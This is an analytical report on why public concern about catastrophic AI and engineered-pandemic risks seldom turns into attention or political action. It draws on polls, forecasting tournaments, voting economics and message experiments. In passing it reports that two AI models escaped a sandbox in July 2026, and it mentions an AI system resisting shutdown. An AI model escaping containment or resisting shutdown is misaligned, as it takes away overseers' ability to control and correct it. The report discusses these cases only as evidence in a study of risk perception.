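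If people lack knowledge, new facts should raise concern in either format, especially among those with low quiz scores, and the story without new facts should have little effect. If the obstacle is remoteness, the story should raise concern with or without new facts. It may also be that only a story with new facts raises concern, because people need both to understand a danger and to picture it. If the bias is motivated, people with something to lose should respond weakly to every version, even when their quiz scores show that they understood it.

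The important measurements would come about six months later. Participants would first name the most important public problems in their own words, before anyone mentioned AI. They would then receive an invitation to sign a real petition, an outcome that *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) has already used with eight British campaigns. Ideally the invitation would seem unrelated to the study, so that nobody signs to please the researchers.

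A long delay makes the experiment expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of new facts, when half of the participants receive them, the researchers need roughly this many people:

number of people = (5.6 ÷ effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an immediate effect of 0.36 would require about 240 people. If 15% of that effect remained at the follow-up, it would be about 0.05, and detecting it would require around 12,500 people to respond at that point. Testing whether facts and stories strengthen each other would require even more people. This may be one reason why so many studies stop right after participants finish reading.

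The researchers could usefully add a risk that specialists agree is tiny, such as a large asteroid hitting the earth this century. If a personal story raised concern about an asteroid as much as one did about AI, the story would be persuading people regardless of the evidence, and its success with AI would not show that it had corrected a mistake. For engineered pandemics, the researchers could use the published history of laboratory accidents and the debate over bird flu experiments, leaving out any technical detail that might help someone repeat the experiments.

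## Could paying little attention be reasonable?

Both explanations assume that people would pay more attention to catastrophic risks if they knew more or thought more clearly. That assumption could be wrong. A woman with a job, two children and one free evening a week has to ignore most of the world's problems, and she may have good reasons to ignore AI and engineered viruses too. She might expect nothing to come of studying them, see that the experts disagree, or distrust arguments she can't check.

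### What an evening of study is worth

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have little reason to inform themselves. Learning about a policy takes time, and one vote almost never decides whether the policy goes ahead. A sensible voter therefore picks up whatever information she comes across and doesn't look for more, which economists call rational ignorance.

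Suppose that a policy on dangerous technology would cut this woman's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 to her. The policy depends on an election, and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it. Her expected private gain from voting the right way is

$10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.001

or a tenth of a cent. If an evening of reading costs her $60 worth of time, she should do something else. The size of the danger hardly matters. Even if the policy saved her from certain death, and she valued that at $10 million, her expected gain would be one dollar.

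The result is very different if she counts other people. The policy also protects 300 million fellow citizens, and if each of them gains as much as she does, the expected benefit of her vote is

300,000,000 × $10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $300,000

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made this argument about voting in 2007. In a larger country, each vote is less likely to be decisive, but a decisive vote benefits more people, and the two effects roughly cancel. Someone who cares even a little about strangers can therefore have a good reason to vote in a national election.

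For most Americans, 1 in 10 million is too high an estimate of the chance of casting the deciding vote. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that the average chance in the 2008 presidential election was about 1 in 60 million, and that it reached 1 in 10 million only in a few closely contested states. At the average chance, the benefit falls to $50,000.

Few people value a stranger's life as highly as their own, and reading only helps if it changes her vote for the better. The table shows the expected benefit of her evening of reading under different assumptions about how much she values strangers' lives and how likely reading is to improve her vote, with the 1 in 10 million chance held fixed.

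| Weight she gives a stranger's gain | Reading is certain to correct her vote | 10% chance that it does | 1% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.001 | $0.0001 | $0.00001 |
| A thousandth of her own | $300 | $30 | $3 |
| A hundredth of her own | $3,000 | $300 | $30 |
| The same as her own | $300,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 |

If the cost is $60, paying little attention is reasonable for some people of ordinary kindness but not for others. The right-hand column is probably the most realistic for AI, because elections are seldom about AI and the candidates may not differ on it. But she can do more than vote, for example by persuading friends.

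Rational ignorance explains well why so few people know what gain-of-function research is. On this account, they lack knowledge but haven't made a mistake. It doesn't justify confidence that there is no danger, because someone who has chosen not to look into a question should be unsure of the answer. Rational ignorance explains low salience poorly. Telling a pollster that AI is the country's biggest problem takes no more effort than naming the cost of living, and the voters in *The Argument*'s poll who expected AI to wipe out humanity had already formed that belief.

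Rational ignorance can also leave a bias in place. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that when a false political belief does the believer no harm, she is free to believe whatever she finds pleasant. A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election, which makes studying the issues a waste of time and also removes a reason to correct wishful thinking.

### Deferring to experts who disagree

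People who can't study a subject usually adopt the conclusions of those who have. Specialists disagree about AI risk, so a layperson might reasonably wait until they settle the matter. She would have less reason to wait if the sceptics just hadn't heard the arguments, and many AI researchers are unfamiliar with the basic concepts of AI safety. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested what happens when sceptics hear the arguments.

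The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and then debated in teams. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar.

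The format may have been partly to blame. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. So in April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, including nine superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

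| | Median hours spent | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |

Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so a simple knowledge gap is a poor explanation for the disagreement. Newcomers at the Harvard event raised their estimates by 12 points in about an hour, whereas the sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject and still put the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 800.

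The institute had picked these people because they disagreed strongly, so some stubbornness was to be expected. But participants in the earlier tournament, which did not select for disagreement, barely changed their views either. This is not unusual to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, and many of the rest said it was complicated.

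#### What the two sides disagreed about

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave fairly similar chances that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned). They differed mostly about timing. Asked when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

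Those dates came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Supplying a missing fact would not resolve this kind of disagreement, though a dramatic event might.

Bias could also have kept the two sides from agreeing. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that the lack of movement in the tournament's forecasts would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of embarrassment. Nobody will score a forecast for 2100 in time to embarrass the forecaster. The strongest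 believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. This pattern suggests some bias among the concerned, but it doesn't show that the sceptics were unbiased.

#### What a layperson should conclude from a split

Waiting for agreement in practice means acting as though the sceptics are right, even though it sounds neutral. If a layperson instead gives both groups equal weight, her estimate depends heavily on the method. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. Converting the two figures to odds and taking the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference as equally important at any level, gives about 1.7%, which is still not close to zero.

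A single probability of AI catastrophe may be misleading. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. This distinction between what is known and what is possible could explain why many more people agree that AI *could* end humanity than that it *will*.

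Even deferring entirely to the sceptics would not justify neglect. A 0.38% chance of nearly all of today's 8 billion people dying amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. When the institute asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts against existential risks, superforecasters gave AI the largest share. They did so although they thought an AI catastrophe improbable. (The question took it for granted that the money would go to existential risks, so it can't tell us whether they would have preferred to spend it on hospitals.)

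### How the sceptics' forecasts have turned out

A layperson who has to choose between experts can look at their records. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but the superforecasters were further off. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

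In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies, whom few Americans trust, had overestimated it only slightly. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by July the companies were already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year.

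These results fit Todd's 2025 argument that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, but he also reports his own mistakes. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect it to solve a famous one until about 2054.

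His finding about the public could be consistent with the AIMS survey, even though Americans in that survey expected very fast progress. Someone can expect "general intelligence" soon and still underestimate progress on a particular test.

Another group did better in a separate set of forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly close. For example, forecasters expected a best score of 40% on a very hard mathematics test, and the actual best was 40.7%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

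The sceptics were wrong about the speed of AI progress, which gives a layperson some reason to worry more, but speed is only part of their case. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So a superforecaster who fully accepted the point about speed might become about four times as worried, but would still be much less worried than the experts. The increase could be larger if artificial general intelligence arrives decades before 2070, since society would have less time to prepare.

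General accuracy doesn't show whose view of long-term risk is right either. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, including ones on climate technology and nuclear weapons, and the institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The forecasting record is a good reason to stop treating superforecasters as the safer choice on AI, though it only weakly supports the concerned group's 20% estimate.

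### Arguments that a layperson can't check

In the 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described reading Immanuel Velikovsky's wildly unorthodox books on ancient history. He found them convincing, then found a rebuttal convincing, and then a reply to the rebuttal. He concluded that in subjects he knew little about, his sense of being convinced was almost worthless, and that he should ignore it and stay with the mainstream view.

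Bayes' theorem supports him. Suppose a woman finds 90% of true arguments on a difficult subject convincing, but also 60% of false ones, because their advocates are skilled. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so if she gave a claim a 1% chance beforehand, she should raise that to about 1.5%, however good the argument seemed. The high ratings for the dummy argument in the AI Impacts poll are some evidence that people are this easy to impress. As AI systems become better at persuasion, the ratio could get closer to 1.

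This kind of caution would explain why someone might read a book about AI risk, find no flaw in its argument, and still change nothing. She would behave like Person B, who underrated the evidence, but she would be reasoning well.

Her caution stops being reasonable if she applies it to only one side. She can't check most of the arguments that AI is safe either, so if she distrusts every argument she can't check, she should be unsure rather than reassured. *Big bang, low bar* makes a similar complaint about the journal *Nature*, which had dismissed warnings from some of AI's leading scientists as "fearmongering narratives". The article argues that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule those warnings out, and that the bar for taking a warning seriously should be low when the possible harm is extreme. She could take a warning seriously on those grounds and still need strong evidence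 to believe it.

It would also be unreasonable to ignore evidence that is easy to check. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration mostly found theory unpersuasive, but said that demonstrations would move them, such as a finding by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A layperson can follow evidence like this without understanding theories such as instrumental convergence. For example, when two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox in July 2026, a layperson could see that a safeguard had failed, though the escape doesn't prove that such systems could threaten humanity.

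Finally, a person can doubt an argument and still take precautions in case it is right. Alexander's caution is mostly about belief, and it was harmless in Velikovsky's case because nobody would have died if Alexander was wrong about ancient Egypt. If proof of an AI catastrophe would arrive only when it was too late to prevent one, waiting for proof is risky. Someone who has no idea which side is right could still sensibly demand independent safety tests.

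### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a very small probability by an enormous loss. Yudkowsky named the problem with such arguments Pascal's mugging, and in 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated it with a story in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the promised sum until the calculated expected gain favours handing over the wallet. Someone who always followed such calculations could be exploited by anyone who made a large enough claim.

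*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* suggests that before acting on such a calculation, we should be confident that the probability is at least some definite amount and have looked for other possibilities with stakes just as high. The second condition matters because remote possibilities can support opposite decisions. If there is a one in a trillion chance that an AI project destroys humanity, there may be a similar chance that it saves humanity from something else.

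This is a good objection to arguments that depend on trillions of possible future people, but it is much weaker against ordinary concern about AI. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' estimate of 3% are on either side of an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, which is about 1%, and people don't usually consider wearing a seat belt a case of Pascal's mugging. A sceptic can reply that these estimates are guesses and that the real probability could be a millionth of a per cent, but she needs a reason for that figure. After 80 hours of work in the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic's estimate was at least one in a thousand.

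The 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election is tiny, but it has evidence behind it, unlike the mugger's promise. Researchers can estimate it from polls and past results, and elections are sometimes decided by very few votes.

### Whether the same excuses work for engineered pandemics

For biological risks, the strength of these objections depends on the size of the disaster. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median biorisk expert gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were much closer, at 0.8% and 3%. A person who refuses to act on a one in ten thousand chance can therefore set extinction aside and still have a serious danger to consider. (Only seven biorisk experts answered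 the final survey, so their medians are rough.)

Laypeople can more easily defer to forecasters about smaller disasters. Superforecasters expected 0.68 pathogen escapes from laboratories by 2050 that would each kill more than 1,000 people, and biorisk experts expected 0.5. A layperson who defers to either group should take laboratory accidents seriously.

Checking the arguments is harder for biology than for AI. The institute kept the questions about extinction and catastrophe out of the main tournament because a written debate about how a pathogen could kill everyone might have spread dangerous information. Participants gave forecasts without explaining them. If the forecasters could not debate the question openly, members of the public have little chance of judging it themselves, so some caution about the most extreme claims is reasonable.

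But she doesn't need those claims to support preparing for pandemics. Tournament teams most often estimated from history that a natural disease kills more than 1% of humanity about once in 300 years, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters thought modern medicine had reduced the risk, but the median estimate was still 3.6% among superforecasters and 8.1% among biorisk experts. Faster vaccines and better monitoring would help against both natural and engineered viruses. There is no comparable history of AI catastrophes to justify precautions to someone who distrusts the theory.

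Rational ignorance is also a weaker excuse here, because some knowledge about pandemics protects the person who has it. Suppose a woman has a 0.1% chance of dying in a severe pandemic, and an evening spent reading about masks and ventilation would let her halve it. At the rate used earlier, that reduction is worth $5,000 to her, and she benefits even if her vote never changes an election.

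## Why does concern rarely become action?

Reading about masks protects the reader, but most other actions a person could take on catastrophic technology risks, such as marching or writing to a politician, protect everyone else far more than the person who takes them. Few people take these actions, even among those who say they are worried.

### Marches, votes and money in 2026

*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people joined PauseAI's London rally on 21 November for a moratorium on advanced AI. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, Anadolu's Albanian-language report on what was apparently the same event, puts the crowd in the hundreds and quotes a marcher who feared an "existential risk". In YouGov's December 2025 poll, 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could threaten humanity. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so even the higher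 crowd figure means about one marcher for every 41,000 concerned adults.

Most causes have far more sympathisers than marchers. But a technology that could kill a large share of humanity can draw a large protest, as nuclear weapons did in June 1982, when about a million people marched in New York. AI has not yet drawn one. On 17 September 2026, in the month of the widely reported warnings, about two dozen people attended a rally in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Hundreds marched in London on 5 December, but they were also protesting against the environmental effects of data centres.

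Data centres also made AI an issue in the American midterm elections in November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this opposition helped shape key races. But a data centre uses local land, water and electricity, so a vote against one is poor evidence that the voter fears extinction.

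Campaign money is also hard to interpret. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million on the midterms, and their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Most Republicans backed by AI groups lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but Democrats won control of Congress, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway.

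The clearest contest over AI rules was a New York primary. The two largest AI-focused political funds are Leading the Future, whose backers include an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, and Public First (not the polling company of that name). Together they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI and who lost the race. These figures come from The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A public backlash can still matter without marches. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI funds changed tactics when they met opposition from both parties.

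There has been less public action on biosecurity, although 86% of voters in the March bioterrorism poll favoured more federal spending on it. In the best-known cases, which are older, people acted against a particular building in their own city, as they have with data centres. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. In Boston, residents' lawsuits helped to delay the most dangerous work at a new laboratory for nearly a decade after construction ended.

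### Other worries come first

Someone who accepts that a danger is real may do nothing for several reasons, and only some of them involve missing knowledge or bias.

| Reason for not acting | Lack of knowledge, bias or neither? |
|---|---|
| Other worries come first | Usually neither; a bias if she ignores the size of the danger |
| Others will pay the cost (free riding) | Neither |
| Nobody else is reacting (bystander effect) | A bias if she reads too much into their calm |
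| Action seems pointless | Lack of knowledge if she is wrong; neither if she is right |
| She doesn't know what to do | Lack of knowledge, but about politics instead of the danger |
| She thinks few people agree | Lack of knowledge, often resulting from a biased impression |

Some psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear displaces an old one. The evidence for this is weak. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in concern about AI's present harms after people read about extinction. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British adults before and during the covid-19 pandemic and found little sign that the pandemic had displaced their concern about climate change.

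People can worry about many problems at once, but they have limited time and votes to act on them. A woman may be as worried about AI as about her rent, and still spend her free evening on an extra shift because she knows it will help with the rent. Her vote also has to cover every issue at once. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in October. In the CBS exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, but they still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Opposition to data centres did help the Democrats overall.

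### Free riding and the bystander effect

A safer world is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they helped create it. Each person is therefore better off if others do the work. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups whose members each have a little at stake organise less well than small groups whose members each have a lot at stake.

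Suppose an AI safety rule is worth $100 to each of a million people and would cost ten companies $5 million each. The public would gain $100 million, twice what the companies would lose. But a company can sensibly hire a lobbyist to save $5 million, while hardly anyone would give up a week's work for $100. This helps explain why the industry had so much campaign money, though not why so many of its candidates lost.

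People who understand the danger can still free ride, but only if they care mainly about themselves, and many don't. In a 2001 experiment by Urs Fischbacher and colleagues, participants could put money into a common fund that benefited the whole group. About a third gave nothing no matter what the others gave, but half gave more when the others gave more. Whether people like those in the second group act depends on what they think everyone else is doing.

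The bystander effect also depends on how other people react. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors ignored it, only 10% of students reported it. A student could reasonably take another person's calm as a sign of safety, but that inference fails when everyone is hiding their alarm while watching the others. Many worried people who never mention AI at work could mislead one another in the same way.

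People in a crowd may also assume that someone else will act, and this need not be a bias. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a case in which any one of N people can prevent a loss to all of them. If acting costs each person a tenth of what she would otherwise lose, nobody can see what the others do, and all of them choose by the same rule, the best they can do individually leaves this chance that nobody acts:

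0.1^(N ÷ (N − 1))

The chance that nobody acts is 1% for two people and almost 8% for ten, and it approaches 10% in a very large crowd. As the crowd grows, each person becomes less likely to act, and it also becomes less likely that anyone will.

Real crowds help more often than the emergency experiments suggest. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and that help was more likely when more people were present. One caller is enough to bring the fire brigade, but changing AI policy takes many people, so a worried citizen has to believe that many others will join her. The experiments are therefore only a loose guide to political inaction.

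### Doubt about whether and how to act

People may do nothing because they doubt that any policy would work or that they could help bring it about. The 86% of Americans who would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards presumably think such rules would help, but many of them may still expect the federal government to ignore what they want. They could be right, since President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and in that case their doubt is neither ignorance nor bias.

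Alarming people more is unlikely to be enough to make them act. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages generally influenced people. The messages worked better when people were also told they were able to take the recommended action.

Concerned people sometimes fail to act only because they lack a plan. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students frightening or milder booklets about tetanus. The frightening ones made students keener to get vaccinated, but this alone had little effect on whether they did. Some booklets also contained a map showing the health centre and suggested that students work out when they could go. About 28% of the students given this plan got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those given only the warnings. The study was small. Most of the students probably knew where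 the health centre was, so the map may have helped by getting them to choose a time.

People who fear AI or engineered viruses have no protective step as simple as getting an injection. To act on their concern, they would have to find out which bill matters, who will vote on it and when. Detailed knowledge of technical ideas such as instrumental convergence would not tell them this.

### Underestimating how many others agree

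People can also underestimate how many others share their concern. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported in 2022 that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that Americans on average put the figure at 37% to 43%. Peter Andre and colleagues found a similar error across 125 countries. In their survey, 69% of respondents said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but the average guess was that 43% would.

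Such guesses may be low because people hear more from opponents than from quiet supporters, or because they take inaction as a sign of indifference. It isn't clear that people make the same mistake about AI, since polls on it have been in the news. Pollsters could easily check by asking people what share of the public would require independent safety standards and comparing the average guess with 86%.

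Correcting the mistake might not produce more action either. In 2016 Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join a pro-democracy march and how many of their fellow students would. They then told some of the students how many actually planned to go. Those who learned that they had underestimated the number became less likely to march, apparently because they felt less needed. Fischbacher's results would lead us to expect the opposite. People may be more willing to give money when others do, but less willing to join a march that they expect to be large without them.

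### The tragedy of the uncommons

In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, each person gains by using up something that everyone shares. Fish stocks fall visibly, so societies can learn from experience to cooperate. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Duke University law professor Wiener (2016) argues that rare catastrophes don't give societies this chance to learn. Wiener gives three reasons why people neglect them: nobody can recall an example, people grow numb to very large numbers of victims, and the threat of punishment fails to deter those who create the risk.

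Legal liability fails to deter companies from taking catastrophic risks, for reasons that have little to do with psychology. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets takes a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion. A court can't take more than the company owns, so the company's expected liability is at most $10 million, a thousandth of the expected damage. If the damage included human extinction, there would be no court to hold the company liable.

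Wiener's argument also explains why these risks lack a constituency, a group whose votes or anger politicians have to consider. Governments often act on an unusual danger after a crisis has frightened the public. *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, Wiener's slides from a 2010 conference, points out that the rarest catastrophes provide no such crisis beforehand, and that preventing them brings no near-term political reward. People saved by prevention don't know they were saved, so they don't campaign as survivors and bereaved families can after a disaster.

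Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. If voters treat pandemics as they treat storms, a politician who pays for better laboratory safety will win few votes for it. Voters' lack of knowledge is partly to blame, since they can't easily see what preparation has prevented.

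The argument fits engineered pandemics better than AI. Wiener's slides list pandemics and bioterrorism as possible examples, but not AI. He expects experts to worry more than the public about the rarest catastrophes, although the public usually worries more than experts about unusual risks. But for AI, the median estimate among ordinary Americans in the AI Impacts poll was higher than the median among AI researchers. AI also produces smaller incidents that people can learn from, such as the sandbox escape in July 2026.

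Wiener doesn't conclude that governments should act on every imaginable catastrophe. The number of scenarios grows as people consider less probable ones, and a precaution against one danger can make another worse. For example, banning some experiments on viruses might prevent an accident but delay a vaccine.

### What Seismic's message test measured

Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, wants more people to care about AI as an issue, and starts with harms they already recognise. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans, recruited online and weighted to match the population by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

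There were 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent therefore saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
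| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling |
| Mental health | Low, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

Messages about existential risk ranked last or second to last with most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children did especially well with women and older people. Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to messages about weapons of mass destruction. These weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people, yet messages about them did better than those about existential risk, so the size of the danger can't be the only thing that put people off. Respondents may have found weapons easier to imagine.

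The scores rank the messages against one another and don't measure action. If respondents found jobs slightly more compelling than extinction, jobs would rank higher whether all of them or none of them would have signed a petition on either issue. Even the winning theme may not lead to political action. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

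Trippenbach and colleagues are also campaigners, and the results support the strategy they recommend. The test included only three messages about extinction, and better ones might have scored higher. It took place eleven months before the warnings of September 2026, so messages about extinction might do better now.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

Researchers can study action more directly by giving people something real to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published in April 2026, reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Participants talked to an AI system for about seven minutes. For most of them, it argued for one of eight real petitions, while a control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Participants could then sign the petition with their name and email address.

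The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition, though only by about £0.08 per person in the first experiment. One of the first experiment's petitions was about nuclear war, and the effects on signing were fairly similar across causes. Apparently people will take at least a small step against a catastrophic risk if someone asks them to and makes it easy.

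The second experiment compared eight strategies. Presenting facts about the issue was the most effective at changing people's opinions but the least effective at getting them to sign.

| Strategy | Increase in share who signed |
|---|---|
| Any combination of the strategies | 23.7 points |
| Plans for when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Step-by-step commitments | 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

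The other four, which included evidence that one person's action makes a difference, had results between those in the last two rows. Even the facts raised signatures substantially, so the experiment doesn't show that information can't prompt action.

The researchers also found almost no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures, either across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment (0.05) or across the eight strategies in the second (0.18). Because these correlations compare versions rather than people, someone whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign. With so few versions, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second (calculated for this report). The poor performance of facts in the second experiment is better evidence that opinion and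 action can respond to different things.

Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition before, while signatures rose most among those who had. If the same is true of AI, explaining the danger again would mainly change the opinions of people who are not yet concerned. The large majority who are already concerned may need someone to ask them to do something specific. However, the researchers paid participants for their time and presented them with the petition. Organising a meeting or changing one's vote takes much more effort, and the experiments did not test actions like these.

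Studies that measure only concern are therefore a poor guide to what people will do. After the Harvard talk, for example, nobody counted how many of the audience later wrote to a politician. Asking people what they intend to do is better, but it still overstates how much they will do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in 2006 and found that when a treatment strengthened people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, their behaviour changed by 0.36. By that measure, a little over half of the change in intention carried over into action. Most of those experiments dealt with personal habits such as exercise, which people can do without others joining in.

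## What follows for informing and involving the public?

Giving people facts can change their opinions without getting them to sign anything, and people sometimes sign when asked even though their opinions haven't changed. Communicators therefore have to decide what is stopping people before choosing how to reach them, because each of the common remedies is based on an assumption about the obstacle.

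| Remedy | What it assumes | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching concepts and facts | People lack knowledge | They learn the material and keep the same priorities |
| Clearer risk figures | People misjudge numbers (cognitive bias) | A neat chart makes a guess look like a measurement |
| Stating expert agreement | People don't know what experts think and would defer to them | People who distrust experts ignore it |
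| Trusted messengers | People reject the source, from loyalty or reasonable distrust | People like the messenger but still don't understand the danger |
| Framing through present harms | The danger feels too remote | People back measures that do nothing about a catastrophe |
| Deliberation | People have had no good reason to study the subject | A few participants learn a lot and nobody else notices |

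### Facts, figures and messengers

Teaching is most promising when the subject is new to people. Newcomers to the argument about AI changed their estimates most at the Harvard event, and many US voters say they know little about gain-of-function research. Teaching is less promising for the voters who already expect AI to wipe out humanity but rank other issues higher.

People also fit new facts into what they already believe about technology. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a common assumption that technology is basically a useful tool. Someone who thinks of AI this way may read a story about a system resisting shutdown as one about a faulty product that its maker will fix.

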